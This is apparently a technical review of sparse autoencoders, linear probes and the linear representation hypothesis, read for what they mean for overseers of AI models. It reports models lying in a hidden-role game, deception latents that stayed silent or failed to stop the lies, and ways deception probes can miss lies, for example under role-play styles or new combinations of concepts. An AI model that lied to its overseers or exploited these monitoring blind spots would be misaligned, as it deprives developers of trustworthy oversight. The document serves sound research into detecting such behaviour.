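Testing the third claim requires an intervention. Researchers usually steer one latent at one strength and check whether the resulting behaviour fits the latent's name. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) varies the strength, steers several latents together, and compares the results with those of steering along random directions.

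One latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, fired most strongly on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They named it "AI self-disclaimer" and steered it while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?":

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Subtracting the latent's direction removes disclaimers, which fits its name (left half of the table), but adding it removes them too. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Only 12 of the 96 replies at that strength were varied and free of repeated phrases, so the change is partly due to the model's output degrading.

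The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting a latent with a similar name reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as expected, but it also raised the share of replies that used "we" more than "I" from 6% without steering to 100%. About 89% of the steered replies passed the same check for variety and repetition. The name was partly right, but nobody could have predicted the switch to "we" from it.

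Steering several latents at once revealed a different mismatch between names and effects. The researchers took three Qwen latents with names to do with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder, none of which suggests a role in writing recipes. Suppressing one at a time left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, some replies kept the form of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. It never happened in 360 replies with other groups of three latents.

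The interventions were extreme, with changes more than half as large as the average activation. Two of the three SAEs were trained on base models, before chat training, and then applied to the chat versions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen latents for more switches like the one in the table and found no other coherent case. Their study shows that a name can pass the usual steering test and still be seriously incomplete, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

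### Lies that deception latents missed

For an overseer, the most worrying error would be a deception latent that stays inactive while the model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for this error with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide their side. Each model read an invented transcript that cast it as the leader of the Fascists, with the other players demanding to know its side. The rules forbade lying, but the ban wasn't enforced, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

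The researchers then used Gemma Scope to examine Gemma 2's lies. Latents with automatic names such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most of them. Only a latent named "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. It might have helped an overseer detect the lies, but not if it activates just as reliably when a player with a secret role tells the truth.

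They also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They tested more than 100 latents related to deception, but the model kept lying. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, it claimed to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering could control at least some topics.

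There are several possible reasons the latents did not activate. They may represent deception as a subject, such as betrayal in a novel, and have little to do with the model's own lies. A more specific latent, perhaps for games with hidden roles, may have absorbed these cases. Or the model may not represent a move in a game as deception at all, much as Gemini seemed to be writing a story when it played the secret service agent. In that case, the latents were correctly inactive, and the experiment provides little evidence about a model that lies to its developers.

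The steering result is also ambiguous, because other latents may have compensated for the ones the researchers suppressed, as seems to have happened with the Qwen recipes. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and call their findings preliminary. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to trust a deception latent based on its name alone.

In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the names and compared Llama's latents across 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of active latents fairly clearly separated the cases in which it traded from those in which it refused. But the latents that differed most had names such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data". Since the prompts differed in wording, the pattern may reflect the wording as well as the model's decision. The experiment also compared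 trading with refusing, so it did not test for lying about a trade.

### What a useful dictionary can and can't tell an overseer

SAEs can still be useful when their dictionaries disagree or a feature is badly named. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE size that suits the task, unless researchers find a better way to identify basic units.

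The example of "short" supports them. Either a single latent for both the word and its first letter or a separate latent for each can rebuild the same activation exactly, and neither description is false. Similarly, a biologist can group animals by ancestry or by habitat, and neither grouping makes the other wrong.

This defence works well for finding leads. Suppose an unexpected latent leads an investigator to a transcript in which a model deleted its logs. The investigator can read the transcript and check what happened, even if another dictionary might lack the latent or its name was slightly wrong. In the title of a 2025 paper, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues similarly recommend using SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites their paper.

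Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't give a reliable count of a model's features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents that share 30% of them contain about 223,000 different latents between them, and a third dictionary would probably add more. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The same method gives 131,000 / 0.3, or about 440,000 features. But SAEs find common features more easily than rare ones, which would make this estimate too low, and some of the unshared latents may not be features at all, which would make it too high. Splitting also makes the count depend on how finely the SAE divides each concept.

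The defence also fails when someone wants to rule out a danger. One SAE is enough to provide a lead, but ruling out deception requires every form of it to activate a latent that the overseer is watching. Training several SAEs would help if one of them lacked a latent by chance. It would help much less with absorption, because training any SAE to use few latents favours leaving a general latent inactive when a more specific one covers the same case.

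## What it means for a model to be linear inside

An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of directions. This describes the model well only if the model stores its concepts in roughly the same way. The idea that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis, but people use that name for several claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The linear representation hypothesis is about the form in which a model holds information between processing steps. It doesn't mean that the processing itself is linear. If every layer only took weighted sums, a single layer could replace the whole stack, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

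### Five claims with one name

1. Some concepts are directions in activation space.
2. All concepts are directions.
3. Each concept has one dimension, so it can be stronger or weaker but can't vary in any other way.
4. Concepts combine by addition.
5. The model's later layers compute with these directions.

The third claim is about the concept, not the activation. *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features* explains this distinction using GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The fourth claim is the core of the definition in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), where a layer represents its features as a weighted sum of vectors.

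| Claim | Does an SAE assume it? | Does the enumeration argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some concepts are directions | Yes | Yes, but it isn't enough |
| All are directions | No, the others can end up in the reconstruction error | Yes, unless researchers can list the others in another form |
| Each has one dimension | Yes | No, if researchers can list a curve as one item |
| They add up | Yes | Yes, if researchers use addition to separate them |
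| The model computes with them | No | Yes |

An SAE assumes that each feature is one-dimensional, because each latent has a single direction and a strength that can't be negative. The enumeration argument assumes that the model computes with these directions, but an SAE doesn't. A complete list of directions wouldn't limit what a model could do if it also computed with something else.

### Evidence that concepts are directions

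The oldest evidence for linear representations is arithmetic on word vectors, such as subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" to get approximately "queen". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) notes that the programs that produced these vectors learned only from which words occur together. It also lists later work in which researchers used linear probes on models that predict the next token. The probes read off the state of an Othello board, whether a statement is true, the latitude and longitude of a place, and the years in which someone was born and died.

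A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering is better evidence of use. Besides steering with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, researchers have steered along a direction that affects whether a chat model refuses a request.

Engels and colleagues trace the hypothesis partly to Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, whose formal account from 2023 connects probes to steering. Their account starts with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Each word has an output vector, which the model compares with its final activation to compute how likely the word is. If the concept is linear, the differences between the paired vectors all point the same way, and that shared direction works as a probe on the activation. Adding a second direction to the activation steers the model, making "queen" more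 likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether to write in English or French.

The two directions generally differ. Park and colleagues show that, with a suitable way of measuring angles, they correspond, and concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. There is no particular reason to use the ordinary dot product as the measure, because you can stretch the space of activations, adjust the output vectors to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. Their account makes "linear" precise for concepts that pairs of words can express, at the point where the model chooses its next token, but it doesn't show that a model stores everything else this way.

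### The "strong" feature hypothesis

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some or many features are directions from the strong hypothesis that all or nearly all are. He considers the weak hypothesis well supported. Finding many directions is little evidence for the strong hypothesis, because researchers found them with methods that look for directions. Smith was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, and he doesn't present it as an attack on the method.

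He thinks work on SAEs often also assumes monosemanticity, meaning that each direction stands for something people can understand on its own. A long enough list of features would completely describe a model only if both this assumption and the strong hypothesis were true.

Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colours and three for shapes. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, which would describe the model less well than the six features.

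A direction could also have a clear function that isn't apparent to someone who sees only the texts that activate it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. Smith saw a milder version of this in Pythia, a family of small language models. Several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the sentences he was studying, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested narrower roles.

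His main argument against the strong hypothesis uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if its behaviour reflects that thing but no part stands for it, as when the chess program finds discovered attacks by search alone. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it wanted to maximise its descendants, though no part of it stands for that goal.

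When Templeton and colleagues estimated how many features their dictionary lacked, they assumed that Claude has a feature for each London street it knows. But Claude might know a street without having a dedicated feature for it. A goal or a tendency to deceive could also lack a dedicated feature, and researchers could then list every direction and still not find it.

The replies to the essay are mostly sympathetic, but some show why its claims are hard to test. One commenter points out that current methods can't distinguish a model whose features aren't all directions from one whose features are all directions but make no sense to people. The commenter had helped test steering on many concepts and took the fact that many didn't steer well as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. Smith agrees that the two possibilities are separate, and adds that the stronger versions seem to predict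 a true set of features that any good enough SAE would find. He knows of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

Another commenter suggests that we would expect a network to represent a concept as a direction when it uses the concept to make a yes-or-no decision, because the decision depends on the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. A concept that the network only combines with others could spread over several dimensions. Smith replies that the question is ultimately empirical, and that the best reason to believe in directions is the number of robust examples people have found.

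In later comments on the essay, Smith says that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions would count against the strong hypothesis. Someone asks whether a language model's blocks of neurons are already an example. A block can read and write directions, but what it does between reading and writing is nonlinear, so whether it counts as an example depends on whether describing it in terms of directions leaves anything out. Smith also warns that people often rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

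### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known exception to one-dimensional features is the way models store the days of the week. Engels and colleagues had to define what counts as an exception, because any two one-dimensional features together take up two dimensions. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two independent features rather than one two-dimensional location feature. Breeds of dog might be separate features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation lets you split it into independent features or into features that never occur together.

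To find such features, they grouped the latents of existing SAEs by how closely their directions aligned, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked 1,000 groups by irreducibility, the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

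They then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 had the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the day to another day's position on the circle. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of the original day could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle. This is good evidence that the calculation uses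 the representation of the day in the plane of the circle.

A circular arrangement of days or months inside a model doesn't show how the model calculates with them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition rather than rotating a point around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14 or 114. Across the questions about months, such transfers produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never the name of a month.

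Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there, do most of that layer's computation for addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The model represents the sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers, most of which need two dimensions, as the circle of months does. It does not rotate the circle of months itself, so someone who inferred that method from seeing the circle would have been wrong.

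### A ring or seven spokes

Even the days of the week may not form a true circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday, while "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday, which suggested that points between the days might represent times between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but also reports that phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size.

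The researchers then asked the model to predict the hour of an event and moved the activation for the day halfway towards its neighbour. The predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model stores the time of day outside the circle.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days, so it didn't fall in the gaps between days either. It moved inwards as the odds became more even. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, like spokes of a wheel.

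This is much closer to what an SAE assumes. Seven latents, one for each day, could represent the spokes, and their strengths could indicate how certain the day is. It also resembles the pentagon in the toy models of superposition, where features that exclude each other share a plane. Superposition alone wouldn't put the days in calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in the training data can.

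They acknowledge that days are especially likely to have separate states, since there are only seven, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a clearer example of a model using a curve in its calculations. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape of any dimension.) To decide when to start a new line in text of fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, then twist this curve to work out how much room is left.

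### How an SAE breaks up a circle

Suppose a model does use every point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers it with n evenly spaced latents, of which one is active at a time. If the activation is at an angle θ from the nearest latent, the best strength for that latent is cos θ, which leaves an error of length sin θ. The angle is never more than π/n (half the gap between neighbours), so the worst squared error is sin²(π/n):

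| Latents | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.96% | 0.32% |
| 64 | 0.24% | 0.08% |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. But three latents 120 degrees apart could rebuild every point exactly if two could be active at once. Training an SAE does little to favour this solution, because the loss penalises active latents. A point halfway between two of the three would need both at strength 1, while a single latent pointing in its direction could represent it alone. Engels and colleagues therefore expect SAEs to learn many latents for a single two-dimensional feature.

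A dictionary with 64 such latents has 64 entries for one variable. Naming the latents from the texts that activate them would give 64 narrow concepts, with nothing to show that they form a circle. The list grows much faster for a variable that can change in two ways, such as position on a sphere. Covering a sphere as finely as 64 latents cover the circle takes at least 1,660 latents.

Misunderstanding why a latent stops firing is more dangerous. Imagine that a model represents how strongly it suspects it is being tested along a curve of this kind, and that an overseer watches a latent named "suspects a test". The latent may cover only mild suspicion. As the model became more certain, the activation would move along the curve, the latent would switch off, and the overseer would think the suspicion had passed. Steering could also mislead the overseer, because turning the latent up would push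 the activation further in a single direction instead of moving it along the curve to stronger suspicion.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five SAE designs on activations in which concepts such as colour, temperature and age form curves or surfaces. None represented a whole shape with a small, fixed group of latents. Most latents covered only part of a shape, and many overlapped. When the concept was calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

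Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. On a circle, this explanation works for small numbers of latents. Two sets of three could be offset by 60 degrees, so that no latent in one had a close match in the other. But if each set had 64, every latent would have a close match, so finely divided curves can't explain much of the disagreement.

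Nearly all the SAE error in the table is nonlinear, and curves like the circle would contribute to it when the dictionary covers them coarsely. This contribution should shrink as dictionaries grow, but in the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models the nonlinear error stayed about the same. Either the extra latents in the larger dictionaries represented other things, or much of the error has another source.

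### Whether a curve refutes the hypothesis

Engels and colleagues don't think so. A circle lies in a flat plane, and the model can add that plane's contribution to those of other features, just as it adds single directions. They therefore change only one part of the hypothesis:

**x** ≈ Σᵢ **V**ᵢ**f**ᵢ

Each **f**ᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and **V**ᵢ maps it into its own small subspace. The features' contributions are still added together. Chris Olah discussed the distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He considers the number of dimensions less important than whether representations are linear in this broader sense. If they weren't, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board". On this view, the circle refutes only the claim that each feature has one dimension.

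Bhalla and colleagues also keep addition in their own model, but they see a sharper conflict with the hypothesis as people usually apply it. The distance between two points on a curve carries meaning, such as how similar two colours are, and a method that treats each direction as a separate concept ignores this. They argue that researchers should treat whole shapes as the basic units, and that many disappointing results with SAEs come from looking for single directions.

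The first answer correctly identifies what the evidence rules out. But the broader hypothesis is easier to satisfy, because any curve in activation space lies in some flat subspace if you allow enough dimensions. It is a definite claim only if the subspaces are small and the model treats them separately. It also doesn't justify the usual way of reading an SAE, which still gives each latent its own name. The enumeration argument could still hold if researchers listed a curve as one item, but they would first have to find the curve and learn which positions on it indicate danger.

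*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell et al., 2025) proposes a theory that could help with the second step. It relates the angle between two activations to the length of the shortest path between them along the curve, and so to how closely related the concepts are. Researchers could use this to work out how far apart two points are in meaning, but they would still need to know what one of the points meant.

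### Codes that use size

A more serious exception comes from recurrent networks. These are an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its information about the sequence in a single list of numbers. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The obvious linear solution gives each position in the sequence its own subspace. The network would then have to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position, and the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 numbers in which to store them.

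Instead, the smallest networks gave each token one direction and used its size to record its position. Suppose the first token has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. The network then stores these sequences as follows:

- A then B is **a** + 0.1**b**.
- B then A is 0.1**a** + **b**.
- A then A is 1.1**a**.

To repeat a sequence, the network outputs the token that makes the largest contribution, removes that contribution, and then does the same with the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

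They tested their explanations by changing one or more tokens in the network's memory and checking whether it then produced the intended sequence:

| Size of memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Size records position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

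Both linear methods fail in the two smallest networks, which is good evidence that these networks work differently. The larger networks have linear subspaces, but the onion method also works on them. So a successful intervention doesn't show that the explanation behind it is the only one that fits.

An SAE might rebuild such a network's memory accurately and still mislead the people using it. It could learn a latent for each token, but "A then B" and "B then A" would activate the same two latents. The order would affect only how strongly each one activates, which most people would read as how much of each token is present. Linear probes failed on these networks too. In networks with a memory of 64 numbers, only probes that decoded the tokens one at a time and fed each result back in could recover the sequence.

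Csordás and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to the claim that all concepts are directions, and it is a clear one. It is much weaker evidence about large language models. Onion representations suit a network that recalls a sequence in order, but they don't let it look up an arbitrary item directly. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could emerge in language models, which also have to fit many features into limited space, but they didn't test this.

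### SAEs built for structured features

Some newer SAEs allow for relationships between features. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, use nested dictionaries, which reduce absorption but make reconstruction slightly less accurate. They don't solve the problem of curves, which Bhalla and colleagues found in all five designs they tested, including Matryoshka.

Valérie Costa and colleagues (2025) changed the SAE's encoder to use matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each chosen to fit what the earlier ones missed. They report that it recovers hierarchical features that ordinary SAEs represent poorly. Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis (2025) replaced directions with quadratic functions, which can describe a curved shape as one unit. They present this as a first step.

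A developer who already has an ordinary SAE can try to group the latents that together represent one feature. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, which was enough to find the circles of days and months. Bhalla and colleagues got better results by looking at which latents fire together and which rarely do, because latents for distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. They used the Ising model, a method from physics, to separate direct relationships between latents from indirect ones. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing.

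However, they compared grouping methods on only three concepts, and they call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. The method also depends on latents firing often enough to reveal how they are related, so it would be hardest to use on the rare latents that overseers may care about most.

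## How linear structure could break down in very large models

Most of the known exceptions to the linear picture come from networks with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Overseers worry most about much larger models, and few people can examine the activations of those. Growth could weaken linear structure in at least four ways, and some of them might leave an SAE's reconstruction error low:

| What changes | What researchers would see | Reconstruction error |
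|---|---|---|
| Too many concepts share the space | Probes and latents respond to concepts that are absent | Rises |
| Meaning lies in how two directions relate | Linear probes stay at chance, while probes that multiply two readings succeed | Can stay low |
| Known concepts meet in new combinations | Readings are right in tests and wrong in use | Can go either way |
| Computation spreads over tokens, layers or weights | One activation reveals little, but several together reveal more | Can stay low |

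### Crowding

A model may store a feature in a form that no simple probe can read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates linear storage from linear read-out. Storage is linear if the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength zᵢ. Read-out is linear if each feature also has a probe whose dot product with the activation is always within a small error ε of zᵢ.

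They ask how many dimensions a model needs for m features if at most k are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the answers are:

- If the reader can use any method, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is an older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The reader searches for the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation.
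- If the reader has only linear probes, k² log m dimensions are enough.
- Linear probes can't manage with fewer than (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

The k² arises because interference adds up. A probe picks up a little of every other active feature, so if each contributes less than ε/k, all k together contribute less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping the overlaps below ε/k takes roughly k²/ε² dimensions. The factor log m accounts for the pair of features that overlaps most.

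Proving that linear probes can't do much better is harder, because a probe can point in a different direction from its feature. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) responds to "cat" but not to "happy", and (0, 1) does the reverse. Garg and colleagues therefore look at how strongly each probe responds to each feature. They use a theorem by Noga Alon to show that, with too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. This produces so many interfering pairs that at least one probe has 2k features interfering with it. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and when those k are active together, the reading is off by more than ε.

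The limit still applies when the probe includes a threshold, an offset or a ReLU. It therefore also applies to SAEs with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, which compute each latent this way.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work out the case of a million concepts with 100 active at once. The top row of this table is their example, and the other rows apply the same formulas to larger numbers:

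| Features | Active at once | Dimensions for any method | Dimensions for linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 920 | 20,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,600 | 35,000 |
| 1 million | 200 | 1,700 | 64,000 |

A typical activation has 4,096 entries, which is enough for the best method but far too few for linear probes. These estimates set the unknown constants to 1, so they are better evidence of the gap between the methods than of how many entries each one needs. In these estimates, the number of features active at once matters much more than the total number of features. Multiplying the total by a thousand raises the number of entries linear probes need by 75%, while doubling the number active at once more than triples it.

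The theorem requires a correct reading for every possible combination of features, even the worst. In a typical combination, much of the interference cancels. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 features active at strength 1, the interference in one reading is usually around √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A probe that counts a feature as present above 0.5 would then report an absent feature about once in 1,500 activations. That may be tolerable for a single probe, but someone who read all million features would find about 700 false ones among the 100 real ones. As crowding increases, a complete list of features can therefore become unreliable long before any single probe does.

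Widening the activation to 16,384 entries would remove nearly all those false readings, but they would return if the model also had 400 features active at once. Whether larger models avoid them therefore depends on whether width keeps pace with the number of active features.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers encouraging evidence that interference between features decreases as models get wider. In a version of the toy model of superposition, the squared overlap between feature directions fell in proportion to 1/width. The squared overlaps between the vectors that real models use to score possible next tokens also fell roughly as 1/width, across four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of these models' loss that depends on size fell as 1/width^0.91, close to the 1/width that the toy model predicts.

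However, a model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, while larger models may represent more concepts and use more of them at once. Liu and colleagues also note that as models grow from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters, they seem to get mainly deeper rather than wider. If so, the overlaps would stop shrinking.

Linear structure may break down most for rare features. In the toy model, only about d²/2 features got well-separated directions in d dimensions, and the less common ones overlapped more. If that formula held in real models, 4,096 dimensions would have room for about 8 million well-separated features, and a billion would need about 45,000 dimensions. A feature for sabotage would probably be rare. Liu and colleagues also suggest that developers could improve smaller models by encouraging superposition, which could increase the overlap between features in the activations overseers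 read.

Crowding would at least be detectable from the reconstruction error. If interference makes the encoder misjudge the features' strengths, the decoder adds them up in the wrong amounts and the error rises, as in the three-spoke example.

### Meaning in the relation between directions

Let a be +1 if a model believes a claim and −1 if it disbelieves it. Let b be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is honest when the two agree, which makes their product +1:

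| | Asserts (b = +1) | Denies (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes (a = +1) | +1, honest | −1, lie |
| Disbelieves (a = −1) | −1, lie | +1, honest |

Suppose all four cases are equally common, so that a, b and ab each average zero. The covariance of ab with a is then the average of a²b. Since a² is always 1, this is the average of b, which is zero. The same holds for b. Honesty is therefore uncorrelated with belief, with assertion and with every weighted sum of the two, even though belief and assertion together determine it. On a graph, the two kinds of lie sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the honest cases.

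If an activation stores whether a model believes a statement along one direction and whether it asserts the statement along another, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reconstruct the activation perfectly, with correctly named latents for belief and assertion. It would still have no latent for lying, which is a mismatch between the two. A standard linear probe trained to detect lying on equal numbers of all four combinations of belief and assertion would do no better than guessing.

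An overseer who knew which two readings to combine could multiply them. An SAE might also solve the problem by learning one latent for each corner of the square. Two of these would cover the lies, "believes but denies" and "disbelieves but asserts". The L1 penalty favours this because one active latent can incur a smaller penalty than two, which is also why absorption happens. But no dictionary has room for a latent for every pair of features, and training would favour the common pairs.

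If the model's later behaviour depends on whether a and b agree, some layer has to compute the answer. That layer may write the answer as a new direction, which the overseer could read instead of working it out from a and b. But a model could lie without ever computing that its statement and its belief differ.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives some evidence on how well probes can read relations as models grow. The study used probes to read which items a prompt had paired together. In Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the probes ended at or barely above chance, perhaps because models that small don't track the pairing at all. From 1 billion parameters up, accuracy was between 65% and 71%, with little difference between sizes. In another family, OLMo 2, the probe ended at 2.33 times chance for the 1-billion-parameter model and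 1.58 times chance for the 13-billion-parameter one, but the code behind those figures is missing, so nobody can check whether the two are comparable.

### Known concepts in new combinations

A probe can pass every test and then fail when two familiar concepts appear together for the first time. For example, a model might store three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. In the training data, concepts 1 and 3 each always appear with concept 2, but never with each other.

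A probe at right angles to direction 2 is unaffected by concept 2. It responds positively to concept 1 and, with equal strength, negatively to concept 3, so after rescaling its reading is z₁ − z₃. In every training example at least one of these two concepts is absent, so the probe tracks concept 1 perfectly. But if a new input contains concept 1 at strength 0.9 and concept 3 at 0.8, the reading is 0.1, and concept 1 seems almost absent. No other linear probe fixes this, because in two dimensions a probe that is unaffected by two of these directions can't respond to the third. If concept 1 were deception and concept 3 were work on the developer's own servers, the overseer would miss deception when the model was working on those servers.

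The true strengths can still be recovered from the activation. The three directions add up to zero, so every set of strengths that reproduces the activation has the form (0.9 + t, t, 0.8 + t). Strengths can't be negative here, so t is at least 0, and the total is smallest at t = 0, which gives the true values. Finding this smallest total requires a separate search for each activation, known as sparse coding, instead of a fixed formula.

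Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training, then measured how accurately each method predicted whether a given concept was above 0.5 in those combinations. With the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate at every size. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts it could no longer learn them, and the average correlation between the recovered and true concepts fell to about 0.3. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

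To find out why the SAEs failed, the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the search. This barely helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were badly wrong. More data didn't fix the SAEs either. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, sparse coding's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples, while the SAEs' correlation remained lower.

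They propose running a new search for each activation, using a better dictionary, and name learning large dictionaries as the main open problem. Each step of the search takes about twice as much computation as one pass through an SAE's encoder, so 100 steps would take about 200 times as much.

On Gemma 2 2B, a real language model, the method averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe. But these tasks don't test new combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for language models that does. So far, the method has been tested against the failure it is meant to fix only on artificial data.

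Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to distinguish answers given under honest and deceptive instructions. The probes scored at least 0.998 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. When the models answered in the style of a character such as a pirate, a poet or a robot, the scores fell sharply, and in the largest model they were no better than random guessing. Adding four such styles to the probes' training data raised their average score on four other styles to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

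A linear probe could therefore still read the signal, but training on narrow examples had made it rely on something else. A developer who can collect varied examples may be able to avoid this problem. It is unclear whether the signal was deception, because the probes scored just as well when the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. They may have detected the instruction instead.

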